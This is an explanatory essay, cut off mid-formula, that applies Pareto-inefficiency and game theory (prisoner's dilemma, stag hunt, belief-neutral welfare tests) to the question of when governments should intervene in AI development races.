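# Pareto-inefficiency as a test for when to intervene in a technology race

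## Races, equilibrium and Pareto-inefficiency

A change is a Pareto improvement when it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The term comes from Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer and economist. An outcome is Pareto-inefficient when such a change was possible but did not happen. Economists have long treated this inefficiency as grounds for a government, or several governments together, to consider intervening. Applying the test to a technology race means working out what outcome the competitors' own choices lead to, then checking whether a Pareto improvement on that outcome is possible.

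The test bears on a current dispute. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) reports that the heads of other American AI firms soon voiced support, and that critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. Later that month six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) points out that the accord sets no limit on speed.

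### What makes a contest a race

A technology race is a contest in which several developers, whether firms or states, gain from being first or ahead, and in which going faster makes development less safe, more expensive or both. Firms can also compete without racing, as bakeries do.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two countries, in which a country that races gives up some safety for speed. A country that wins safely scores 1 and a country that loses safely scores 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. If W is zero, losing safely is as good as winning safely, so neither country has a reason to hurry. The harm from losing control of the technology can exceed the benefit of winning.

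Fudenberg and Koh model the reward for racing as part of each firm's running profit, exp(αA − βB), where A is the firm's own technological capability and B is its rival's. A firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. They assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance at the same pace, and racing would benefit both if there were no danger. But once the leading firm's capability passes a safety threshold, which advances at a steady rate, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s, but in those earlier models research creates no such shared hazard.

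### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, *players* are the parties who make choices. In a race, they are the developers. A *strategy* is a player's plan of action, in the simplest case a single choice between developing safely and developing unsafely. A *payoff* is a number that represents how well a player does, by its own standards, once everyone has chosen. An *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of choices where no player would gain by changing only its own choice.

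Take an illustration with two developers, A and B. If both develop safely, each earns 59 points; a developer who stays safe alone earns 5.4. Unsafe development is faster. It would earn 68 points each if both chose it, and 121.6 for a developer who chose it alone, but with probability p a disaster wipes out what an unsafe developer has won. With p at one quarter the expected payoffs are these, A's first in each pair:

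| | B develops safely | B develops unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **A develops safely** | 59, 59 | 5.4, 91.2 |
| **A develops unsafely** | 91.2, 5.4 | 51, 51 |

Suppose B develops safely. Then A gets 59 by doing the same and 91.2 by cutting corners. Suppose instead that B develops unsafely. Then A gets 5.4 by staying safe and 51 by joining in. Unsafe development pays A more whatever B does, which makes it what game theorists call a dominant strategy. B faces the same numbers. Both therefore develop unsafely, each gets 51, and neither can do better by a change of its own. (Payoffs in this order make the game a prisoner's dilemma, one of several games that a race can turn out to be.)

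A game can have more than one equilibrium. If p rises above 0.515, a lone unsafe developer can expect less than 59, so safe development by both becomes an equilibrium. Unsafe development by both also remains an equilibrium until p reaches about 0.92, because below that neither developer wants to be the only safe one. An equilibrium is also not a forecast of behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a behavioural study of a stylised race, participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices and to their own place in the race, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

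### Pareto improvement, dominance and inefficiency

In the table, both developers get 51, although both could have gotten 59. To state this generally, let F be the set of feasible outcomes and uᵢ(x) the payoff of party i in outcome x.

- Outcome y *weakly dominates* x when uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every party i, and uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(x) for at least one.
- Outcome y *strictly dominates* x when uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(x) for every party i.
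- Outcome x is *Pareto-inefficient* when F contains some y that weakly dominates it, and *Pareto-efficient* when F contains none.

A move from x to an outcome that weakly dominates it is a Pareto improvement. Some definitions are stricter. Arrow, in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, calls an allocation efficient if no other would make every individual better off, and Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, also requires every player to gain. Under these definitions, being able to raise A from 51 to 59 while leaving B at 51 would not make the original outcome inefficient. The stricter and weaker definitions agree when the parties can pay one another, because A could give B some of the gain so that both are better off.

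A dominant strategy is best for one player whatever the others do, whereas Pareto dominance compares whole outcomes across all the parties. If p in the illustration falls from 0.25 to 0.1, unsafe development is still each player's dominant strategy, but two unsafe developers now get 61.2 each, more than the 59 they would get from mutual safety. The outcome is then efficient as far as the two of them are concerned, as it is whenever p is below about 0.13. So we can't tell whether the outcome is efficient just from the fact that each developer feels compelled to race.

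The test also depends on which outcomes are included in the feasible set, F. Any real outcome looks poor compared with an imaginary one, such as a race at full speed in which nothing can go wrong. Mutual safety belongs in F only if some arrangement could bring it about, which may not be possible if no one can tell safe development from unsafe. Both developers must also switch to safe development to achieve the improvement. If only A switches, A's payoff falls from 51 to 5.4 and the pair's combined payoff falls from 102 to 96.6. The improvement exists whether or not the developers are aware of it. As Dasdan notes, the comparison is between payoffs as the model represents them, and it is a further assumption that the developers recognise their common advantage.

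Pareto-efficiency is a weak standard. Three of the four outcomes in the table meet it, including the two in which one developer gets 91.2 and the other gets 5.4, because any move away from those two would leave the winner worse off. In a contest where one side's gain always equals the other's loss, every outcome is efficient. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an arms race in which each country's security equals its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number measuring the intensity of the rivalry. If ψ is exactly 1, the two payoffs always sum to zero, and neither country can gain security except at the other's expense. The paper concludes that competing countries will choose less safety than is globally optimal. When ψ is 1, that conclusion needs a standard of welfare wider than the two countries' security, one that includes the harm from an unsafe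 system.

### Externalities and the first welfare theorem

An externality is a harm or benefit to others from one party's choice that does not enter that party's own payoff. In the classic account, *The Economics of Welfare*, the English economist Arthur Pigou describes a person who, while providing a paid service to a customer, incidentally helps or harms third parties who cannot be made to pay for the help or cannot enforce compensation for the harm. One of his examples is factory smoke, which dirties a town's washing and damages its buildings without the factory paying for either. The table also shows an externality. Starting from mutual safety, A gains 32.2 by switching to unsafe development, while B loses 53.6, which does not enter A's payoff.

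Externalities matter to the case for intervention because of the first welfare theorem, which sets out when self-interested choices lead to an efficient outcome. In Arrow's (1970) version, in *Political and Economic Evaluation of Social Effects and Externalities*, households choose what they like best and firms choose what is most profitable, all taking the same prices as given. Total consumption equals what firms produce plus the resources available at the start. Arrow also requires "universality of markets", meaning that a household's wellbeing depends only on what it buys for itself, and the production plans open to a firm do not depend on other people's decisions. Under these conditions, the equilibrium is Pareto-efficient.

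If a household prefers some other bundle of goods to the one it bought, it must have been unable to afford that bundle. An allocation that made somebody better off and nobody worse off would therefore cost more, at the going prices, than all households together have to spend. But firms have already chosen the most valuable production plans open to them, so the economy cannot supply anything worth that much.

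A technology race fails these conditions in several ways. There are few developers (Gan models three laboratories, and Fudenberg and Koh model two firms), so each one's decisions change the terms on which the others compete. No developer can take those terms as given the way a wheat farmer takes the price of wheat. Developers also affect one another directly. The first to arrive may deny later developers a patent or a strategic position, so the plans open to each developer depend on the plans of the others.

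The shared danger is the clearest breach of the conditions under which an equilibrium is efficient. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys every laboratory's stake, but each laboratory counts only its own share of the hazard its speed adds, which is a third when there are three laboratories. The others have no market in which to charge it for the rest.

Harm to rivals needs more careful treatment because it is common in ordinary competition. Pigou thought it a fallacy to count established producers' losses as a social cost when a better method lowers their prices, since buyers gain what those producers lose. But he thought that where there are few sellers, advertising meant only to draw customers from one firm to another brings the public little or nothing. As with spending on armaments, each side gains from its own spending, but when rivals spend equally their efforts can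 cancel out. Racing can include both useful and wasteful effort. A faster developer may bring the public a useful product sooner, or may only release it a month before somebody else would have.

The theorem gives conditions that guarantee efficiency, but an equilibrium can still be efficient when one of them fails. In the illustration with p at 0.1, each player damages the other's prospects, yet neither would prefer mutual safety to the outcome. Externalities can also offset each other. Pigou observed that inventors often cannot keep the benefits of their work, which soon pass to the public as lower prices, and a race for a large prize may partly correct for that. Arrow claims only that the failure of a condition is "presumably a sufficient condition for considering resort to nonmarket channels". To show that a particular race is inefficient, one still has to identify a better outcome.

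### From market failure to a criterion for intervention

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that under certain conditions the pursuit of self-interest promotes the general welfare. Pigou asked where it fails to do so. Using the national dividend, roughly a country's total output, as his yardstick, he compared what an investment yields to the investor with what it yields to everyone. Where the two diverge, a government can discourage the activity with taxes or encourage it with bounties. Pigou held that such a divergence creates a "prima facie case for public intervention", and that the case remains prima facie until one has examined the authority that would intervene, since public bodies are prone to ignorance, pressure from organised groups and corruption.

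Economists later called this problem "market failure". Marciano and Medema (2015), in *Market Failure in Context*, trace the term's use in economics to Francis Bator of MIT, whom they also credit with coining "externalities". Bator (1958), in *The Anatomy of Market Failure*, applied "market failure" to cases in which an idealised system of markets and prices fails to sustain worthwhile activities or stop harmful ones. Bator asked whether markets reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, whereas Pigou had looked at the size of the total. A change can increase the total without being a Pareto improvement. For example, when A is already developing unsafely and B switches from safe to unsafe development, the combined payoff in the table rises from 96.6 to 102, but A loses 40.2.

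Economists first offered market failure as an explanation of why a need for public spending might arise, but by the end of the twentieth century policy analysts were using it as a diagnostic test for the exact scope and nature of intervention. Zerbe and McCurdy, who describe this change in *The Failure of Market Failure* (1999), regard the concept as flawed. Their criticism is at least partly right. Arrow had already traced market failure to the costs of creating and running markets, and had noted that the alternatives to markets have such costs too, so an analyst who compares any real arrangement with a costless ideal will always find a failure. Arrow also saw no reason why the remedy had to come from government, since an accepted social norm, for example, can sometimes make up for what a market lacks.

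The criterion that comes out of this history is that one should intervene in a race when its equilibrium is Pareto-inefficient and the intervention yields an improvement. The second condition guards against comparing the equilibrium with a costless ideal. Applying the criterion is harder than stating it, and raises four questions.

Whether a race is Pareto-inefficient depends on whose interests are counted. Two developers who agree to slow down may both gain while their customers wait longer and pay more. Arrow quotes Smith's remark that people of the same trade seldom meet without the conversation ending in a conspiracy against the public. Counting only the developers can also understate the benefit of slowing down, because it ignores any harm the race does to others. Gan's benchmark, a common pace for all laboratories that maximises their joint payoff, omits both the benefits to consumers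 and any losses beyond the laboratories' own stakes.

To show that the equilibrium of a real race is Pareto-inefficient, one has to work out what the equilibrium is, describe an alternative that the parties could actually reach, and establish that none of them would be worse off under it. This is easier in the table, which lists every outcome and every payoff.

Pareto-inefficiency is a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't measure how much developers lose by racing. In the illustration, racing loses each developer 8 points out of a possible 59 when p is 0.25, and about half a point when p is 0.14, but the race is Pareto-inefficient in both cases.

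The developers themselves might be able to improve on the race's outcome. Fudenberg and Koh studied when profit-maximising firms would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. Where firms would not slow down, an outside authority has to work with limited information and powers, and Arrow warned that the most it can achieve may be a "second best".

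## Choosing whose welfare counts, by which alternatives and whose probabilities

Before calling a race Pareto-inefficient, an analyst has to choose which parties to count, which alternatives to compare the race with, and whose probabilities to use when the outcome is uncertain. Changing any one of these choices can reverse the conclusion.

### Which parties count

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) consider three groups that an AI system can help or harm: the companies that develop it, its users, and the public. Users have some influence through what they buy, but Askell and colleagues expect that influence to be weak for AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex system is. Members of the public have less influence, even when a product could injure them. In 2018, for example, Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000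 vehicles over a possible brake fault that could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars.

Suppose there are two developers, A and B, and everybody else counts as one party, the public. With restraint, each developer gets 5 and the public gets 10. The table compares this with four possible results of racing.

| | A | B | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
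| **Racing (i): everyone loses** | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| **Racing (ii): developers lose, public gains** | 3 | 3 | 15 | 21 |
| **Racing (iii): developers gain, public loses** | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| **Racing (iv): everyone gains** | 6 | 6 | 15 | 27 |

If racing is the equilibrium in every case and restraint is the only alternative, an analyst who counts only the developers will find the race inefficient in cases (i) and (ii), where racing gives them 3 instead of 5, and efficient in cases (iii) and (iv), where it gives them 6. Counting the public as well confirms the verdicts on (i) and (iv) but changes what one should think of (ii) and (iii).

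In case (ii) the race harms the developers and benefits the public, as in much ordinary competition. If the developers agreed to slow down, each would gain 2, and they could truthfully say the agreement benefited them both. But it would be a cartel, because the public would lose 5. The race is therefore efficient once the public's welfare counts. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which favours cooperation on safety research, warns that agreements between competitors can raise prices, restrict output, reduce quality and stifle innovation. An agreement to develop more slowly looks a lot like a restriction on output, whatever the motive.

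Gan's model leaves out benefits to consumers, so it cannot show whether a common limit on research would help them. Under such a limit, the laboratories would devote more computing power to customers, but better models would reach those customers later. Gan would distinguish agreements on safety standards and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless. The developers' payoffs cannot show whether a pledge to slow down would help the public, because they are the same in cases (i) and (ii), even though the pledge would protect the public in one case and benefit the developers at the public's expense in the other.

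Case (iii) produces the opposite mistake. The race raises each developer's payoff from 5 to 6 and lowers the public's from 10 to 4, as could happen if developers kept the profits from an early release and bystanders suffered most of the accidents. A test that counts only developers would not classify this race as Pareto-inefficient. Adding the public doesn't change that result, because restraint would still lower each developer's payoff by 1. Anyone who wants to intervene in case (iii) needs either transfers or a standard other than Pareto's.

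When transfers are impossible, counting another party cannot make an efficient race inefficient, unless the original parties were all indifferent between the race and some alternative. The new party is one more that an alternative must not make worse off. When transfers are possible, counting another party can make an efficient race inefficient, because that party may be willing to pay the others for restraint.

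The verdict also depends on what developers care about. Askell and colleagues often assume that companies seek only profit in order to analyse a worst case, but they believe many AI companies would prefer risk levels closer to the social optimum. Suppose that in case (iii) each developer values a point for the public a quarter as much as a point for itself. Racing is then worth 7 to each developer and restraint is worth 7.5, so the race is inefficient by the developers' own standards.

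Future people are the hardest party to include. They would suffer from a permanent catastrophe and benefit from earlier inventions, but they can't buy, vote or bargain. If they would get 8 from restraint and 2 from racing, the race in case (iv) would no longer be better for everyone. Including them also raises what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. A race that changes the course of history also changes who is born, and people who exist only because of the race could not have been better off without it. An analyst can avoid this problem by treating "future generations" as a single party, whoever they turn out to be, but the analysis then no longer compares how particular people fare.

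### Which alternatives count

The broadest set of alternatives contains everything an all-knowing, all-powerful planner could impose. A narrower set contains only the agreements developers can enforce, and another contains only what a regulator can achieve with the information it has. An outcome is *constrained efficient* when nothing in the restricted set dominates it. As the set shrinks, it becomes easier for a race's outcome to qualify as constrained efficient.

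Gan's illustrative calculations show how much the set of alternatives can matter. Three racing laboratories put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research and get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they can adopt any common share, the one that maximises their joint payoff is 0.06 percent, which lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. If the common share may delay them by no more than 12 months, the best share is 7.7 percent, which leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. The race is inefficient for the laboratories in both comparisons, but the first offers a much larger improvement. Even that broader comparison omits some alternatives, such as letting one laboratory continue while the others stop.

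The cost of enforcement can change the verdict. In case (i), suppose that restraint requires inspections and the developers pay for them. If inspections cost each developer 1, restraint yields 4, 4 and 10, which is still better for everyone than 3, 3 and 4. If inspections cost each developer 2.5, each gets 2.5 from restraint and would rather race.

A race can also be constrained efficient because the regulator lacks information. If a regulator can't tell whether a race is case (i), in which everyone loses, or case (iv), in which everyone gains, it must order restraint in both or in neither. With a 30 percent chance that everyone loses, the race is worth an average of 5.1 to each developer and 11.7 to the public. Restraint in both cases would give each developer 5 and the public 10, which is worse for everyone on average. An all-knowing planner would impose restraint only in case (i), raising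 the averages to 5.7 for each developer and 13.5 for the public. The race is therefore constrained efficient, because the regulator can't make everyone better off on average, even though the planner could.

Transfers count as alternatives only if someone can make them. In case (iii), everyone would gain from restraint if the public paid each developer a little more than 1. But a large and scattered public may have no way to collect the money or enforce the agreement.

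### Before and after the outcome

If the regulator instead thinks cases (i) and (iv) are equally likely, the race is worth 4.5 to each developer and 9.5 to the public, and blanket restraint is a Pareto improvement. But if the race turns out to have been case (iv), everyone will wish the regulator had stayed out. Economists call a judgement made before the outcome is known *ex ante* and one made afterwards *ex post*.

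In a race for a prize, the ex ante and ex post tests usually give different results, because somebody wins. Suppose two developers each get 5 from restraint. If they race, the winner gets 9 and the loser gets −3, having spent its money for nothing. With even chances, racing is worth 3 to each of them, so ex ante both would be better off with restraint. Ex post, restraint would have left the winner worse off, so without transfers the race doesn't count as inefficient, whichever developer wins.

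In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) trace the distinction to economists writing from the late 1960s onwards, who noticed that an allocation could be efficient ex ante while sharing risk badly. In one ex post approach, a planner looks at the payoffs people would receive in each possible outcome and weights the outcomes by a single set of probabilities instead of each person's own. The planner then needs a way to choose those probabilities.

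### Unanimity for contradictory reasons

Now suppose each developer believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning. The payoffs are the same as before, and restraint still gives each developer 5.

| Chance that A wins | A's expected payoff from racing | B's expected payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent (A's belief) | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| 50 percent | 3 | 3 |
| 30 percent (B's belief) | 0.6 | 5.4 |

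Each developer expects 5.4 points from racing, so both prefer it to restraint. A developer would prefer racing if it put its chance of winning anywhere above two thirds. The ordinary Pareto test uses each party's own probabilities, so the race counts as a Pareto improvement on restraint. But the developers' estimates of their chances of winning add up to 140 percent, so at least one is too high. Whoever wins, the two will have 6 points between them instead of 10.

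The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), he imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some want it because they expect foreign goods and customs to sweep away the old way of life, others because they expect the traffic to be too light to disturb it. Mongin argues that an outside observer's only reasons for building the bridge are the people's own, and that because these conflict, their agreement carries no weight. This doesn't mean that the observer should oppose the bridge or that anyone is irrational, since each person in Mongin's analysis acts sensibly on coherent beliefs.

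Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give an example much closer to a race. Two gentlemen agree to a duel that either could call off. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Both prefer to fight because each thinks he has at least an 85 percent chance of winning. If they held similar beliefs about who would win, there would be no duel.

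An agreement on restraint can also be spurious. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a two-thirds voting rule because each side believes that more than two thirds of voters share its view. Similarly, two developers might both agree to a pause because each believes that it is ahead and that the pause will lock in its lead.

### Repairs to the Pareto test

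Mongin tentatively suggests respecting a unanimous preference only when people agree both about which events are more likely and about which results are better. The developers disagree about both, so their shared wish to race would not count under this rule, though that alone wouldn't show that restraint is better.

Mongin then shows that even agreement about probabilities can mislead. In the example, an urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Someone who drew a white ball will think the other person probably drew a black one, and so will say that the number of white balls drawn is more likely odd than even. If both people say this, an observer can work out that both drew white, which makes the number even. Developers could be in a similar position if each had privately found one of two faults that are dangerous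 only in combination. Both would call a disaster unlikely, but someone who knew about both faults would disagree.

Gilboa and colleagues, who gave the example of the duel, propose that society should have to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone assigns the same probabilities to the options' results. They prove that society's probabilities, and the value it places on results, must then be weighted combinations of its members'. Giving the developers equal weight puts A's chance of winning at 50 percent, so racing is worth 3 to each and restraint is better. But the theorem doesn't fix the weights, and putting all the weight on A would make racing better, by 5.4 to 5. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that, as in the urn problem, the same-probabilities condition can require society to go against what everyone would prefer if they pooled their private information.

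Another repair keeps each person's own preferences but adds a second condition. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) count a change as an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it given their own beliefs, and there is also some single belief under which they would all prefer it. They aim to rule out pure bets while allowing people with different beliefs to share risks. Suppose a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90 percent chance of success, and an investor thinks it has a 30 percent chance. The start-up will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the $1 million invested if it fails. The investor supplies the $1 million in return for half the profit. This deal passes because both want it given their own beliefs, and both would still want it if the investor shared her belief. A bet on the future price of oil between two people with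 opposite forecasts fails because no single belief would make both of them want it.

The developers' race also fails the no-betting test as an improvement on restraint. For a single belief to make both developers want to race, it would have to give each of them more than a two-thirds chance of winning, which is impossible. But restraint isn't an improvement on the race either, because each developer, going by its own belief, would rather race. The test therefore leaves the two options unranked. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) sets a stricter test, under which everyone must prefer the change according to each person's belief. This test also leaves the options unranked, because A would expect only 0.6 from racing by B's belief and would lose from restraint by its own.

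The no-betting test allows the shared belief to be one that nobody holds. This weakness matters for technologies about which people make extravagant promises. Suppose there is a third possible result, in which the race produces something so valuable that both developers get 50, and both consider it impossible. A shared belief that gave this result a 5 percent chance, and split the rest evenly between the two developers winning, would make racing worth 5.35 to each. The race would then pass the test, although neither developer had changed its mind. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that one must define the possible results with care. They allow such beliefs because, when people disagree, at least one of them is wrong and all of them may be.

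Brunnermeier and colleagues offer a test that can support restraint. Their example is a bet between two men over whether a pillow contains natural down or polyester. Each is 90 percent sure he is right. They must cut the pillow open to find out, after which the loser will pay the winner $100 and the winner will spend $50 replacing the pillow. Each expects to gain $35, but together they are certain to lose $50. The planner evaluates the bet under each man's belief and every weighted average of the two, without deciding who is right. A bet that is inefficient under all of these beliefs is "belief-neutral inefficient".

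For the developers, this means checking every chance of A winning from 30 to 70 percent. Across that range, their payoffs total 6 from racing and 10 from restraint, so a planner who adds them up will favour restraint. A planner who won't add up payoffs can reach the same verdict with transfers. If A's chance is 70 percent, racing is worth 5.4 to A and 0.6 to B. Restraint with a payment of 2 from B to A is better for both, giving them 7 and 3. If A's chance is 30 percent, A pays B, and at 50 percent no payment is needed. Without transfers, the Pareto version of the test is inconclusive, because A expects to be slightly worse off under restraint.

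The no-betting and belief-neutral tests differ in how much weight they give to what developers want. Brunnermeier and colleagues justify setting aside people's preferences under their own beliefs by assuming that the planner knows some of those beliefs are distorted. This assumption seems reasonable when two developers each claim a 70 percent chance of winning the same prize, but not if they have different prizes in mind, since both could then be right.

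Getting the developers to agree about the odds might not be enough. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) considers people who find a range of probabilities plausible and call one option at least as good as another only if that holds across the whole range. Suppose both developers accept that A's chance of winning is between 30 and 70 percent. A can't rule out 70 percent and B can't rule out 30, so neither will say that restraint is at least as good as racing. They are unanimous and share the same beliefs, but each relies on a different end of the range. Kurata and Nakamura would give weight to such agreement only where people's tastes about the results do not conflict.

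Disagreement about danger is harder to handle than disagreement about who will win. Suppose the developers will get 3 each on average from racing, but A is certain that the public will get 15, as in case (ii), and B is certain that it will get 4, as in case (i). The total from racing is 21 under A's belief and 10 under B's, compared with 20 from restraint. The belief-neutral test is then inconclusive, and Brunnermeier and colleagues advise planners not to intervene in such cases. This default is questionable for a race that might end in an irreversible disaster, because it lets the most optimistic party decide.

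A planner could instead average the two beliefs, which would make the race worth 15.5 and favour restraint. But Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, finds that averaging is hard to justify if the planner suspects that everyone's beliefs are distorted. Under the paper's assumptions, a planner who wants to guard against such errors will adopt one person's belief rather than an average. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) similarly finds that it is difficult to respect every unanimous preference without ignoring some people altogether.

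Still, the planner may not need a precise probability. In this example, racing produces the larger total only if it has more than about a 91 percent chance of benefiting the public. Brunnermeier and colleagues allow a planner to exclude beliefs that the evidence rules out, so evidence that the chance is below 91 percent would be enough to favour restraint.

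## Working out which game the developers are playing

Once an analyst has settled whose welfare counts, the next task is to find the equilibrium and check whether the parties could have done better. Leave the public aside for now, and suppose that two developers in identical positions each choose once between racing and restraint. Four payoffs then describe the whole situation, and game theorists give them traditional letters:

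- R, the reward, is what each developer gets if both show restraint.
- T, the temptation, is what a developer gets by racing alone.
- S, the sucker's payoff, is what a developer gets by showing restraint alone.
- P, the punishment, is what each developer gets if both race.

If P is greater than S, mutual racing is an equilibrium, because neither developer would gain by stopping alone. If R is greater than T, mutual restraint is an equilibrium. If P is greater than S and T is greater than R, racing gives a developer a higher payoff whatever the rival does, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium. If R is greater than P, both developers are better off under mutual restraint than under mutual racing.

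### Four kinds of game

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses game theory to study AI risks, counts 144 strategically distinct games with two players and two choices, of which 12 are symmetric. Races are a narrower group because a developer normally does better when its rival shows restraint, whatever its own choice, so R is greater than S and T is greater than P. Four different payoffs can be ordered in 24 ways, but only six meet both conditions. Five of the six belong to the types in this table.

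| Game | Order of payoffs | Equilibrium | Is mutual racing dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadlock** | T > P > R > S | Both race | No |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | T > R > P > S | Both race | Yes |
| **Stag hunt** | R > T > P > S | Both race, or both show restraint | Yes |
| **Harmony** | R > T > S > P, or R > S > T > P | Both show restraint | Yes, but it isn't an equilibrium |

The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but can each catch a hare alone. Some authors call it a trust dilemma, an assurance game or a coordination game. The sixth order, T > R > S > P, is the game of chicken, in which each developer wants to race only if the other doesn't. Its equilibria are the two outcomes where one developer races alone, and both are efficient unless transfers are possible.

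The same race can change from one type of game to another as the danger grows. In the opening illustration, the race changes from deadlock to prisoner's dilemma, then to stag hunt, and finally to harmony, but a disaster there wipes out only the unsafe developer's own winnings.

### An example with a shared disaster

Suppose instead that a disaster hurts both developers. Each can race to build a powerful technology or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. A developer that wins the race safely gets 10, and its rival gets −4. With probability q, the winner's technology causes a disaster, and both get −90. If both race, each wins half the time. The payoffs are:

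- R = 0
- T = 10(1 − q) − 90q = 10 − 100q
- S = −4(1 − q) − 90q = −4 − 86q
- P = 3(1 − q) − 90q = 3 − 93q

| Chance of disaster, q | Both pause (R) | Race alone (T) | Pause alone (S) | Both race (P) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0 | 8 | −5.72 | 1.14 | Deadlock |
| 5 percent | 0 | 5 | −8.3 | −1.65 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 percent | 0 | −10 | −21.2 | −15.6 | Stag hunt |

P is positive only when q is below 3/93, or about 3.2 percent. Below that point, racing is efficient for the two developers, and an agreement to pause would leave each of them worse off. Between 3.2 and 10 percent, both would be better off pausing, but each would still gain by racing while the other paused. Above 10 percent, T is negative, so a developer that is sure its rival has paused will pause too.

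Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout, because P exceeds S by 7(1 − q). If its rival is racing, a developer that also races gets an even chance of winning without adding to the danger, because in this model only the winner's technology can cause the disaster.

The payoffs change in proportion to q, so a developer that is unsure of q needs only the average of its estimates. If it thinks 2 percent and 20 percent are equally likely, it should act as though q were 11 percent, and at that value the game is a stag hunt.

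### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

People who think an AI race is unavoidable often describe a prisoner's dilemma, whether or not they use the term. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms-control agreement on superintelligence would be unstable because the incentive to break it would be too great. Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, argued in 2026 that mutual deterrence cannot work for AI as it does for nuclear weapons. A country can build a nuclear weapon without firing it, and can fire back if attacked, but a country that has paused AI development cannot retaliate if a rival secretly builds a well-aligned superintelligence. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

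An essay from August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, answers both writers with the model on which the example above is based. Let W be the value of winning safely and |D| the size of the loss in a disaster, with a mutual pause worth 0. Racing against a rival that has paused is worth (1 − q)W − q|D|. This is zero when

q* = W / (W + |D|).

Above q*, the game is a stag hunt. If disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, q* is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, q* is 1 percent. Ash's figure of more than 50 percent would be right only if disaster were no worse than winning is good. The essay assumes that losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, so two racing developers can expect no gain even without a disaster. Under that assumption, deadlock doesn't occur, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma for every q between zero and q*. The example has a deadlock because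 it sets the loser's payoff at only −4.

The formula is correct for this model, but the essay also argues that, given what the AI companies themselves believe, the game is already a stag hunt. It notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10 percent or more. These estimates don't establish q, the chance of disaster if a particular race goes ahead, or show how much the speaker values winning. A commenter on the essay objected that leaders might see superintelligence as their chance to escape ageing and death. Someone who valued winning that highly could have a q* close to 50 percent.

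The conclusion also depends on the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The essay's author acknowledged in a reply that if a loser's system could cause one too, harmony could replace the stag hunt when the danger is high. In the example, suppose that each racing developer has an independent chance q of causing the disaster. If both race, the danger is 2q − q². At q = 20 percent this is 36 percent, so P falls to −30.5 while S stays at −21.2, and pausing is now better whatever the rival does. In this version the game is never a stag hunt. It is a deadlock when q is below 1.6 percent, a prisoner's dilemma from there up to 7.5 percent, chicken up to 10 percent and harmony above that.

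### RAND's two-country model

In the essay's model, restraint means that nobody builds the technology. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, assumes that somebody will certainly build it. Two countries each choose either a baseline pace of development or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that gets there first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

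Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), at a cost of c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

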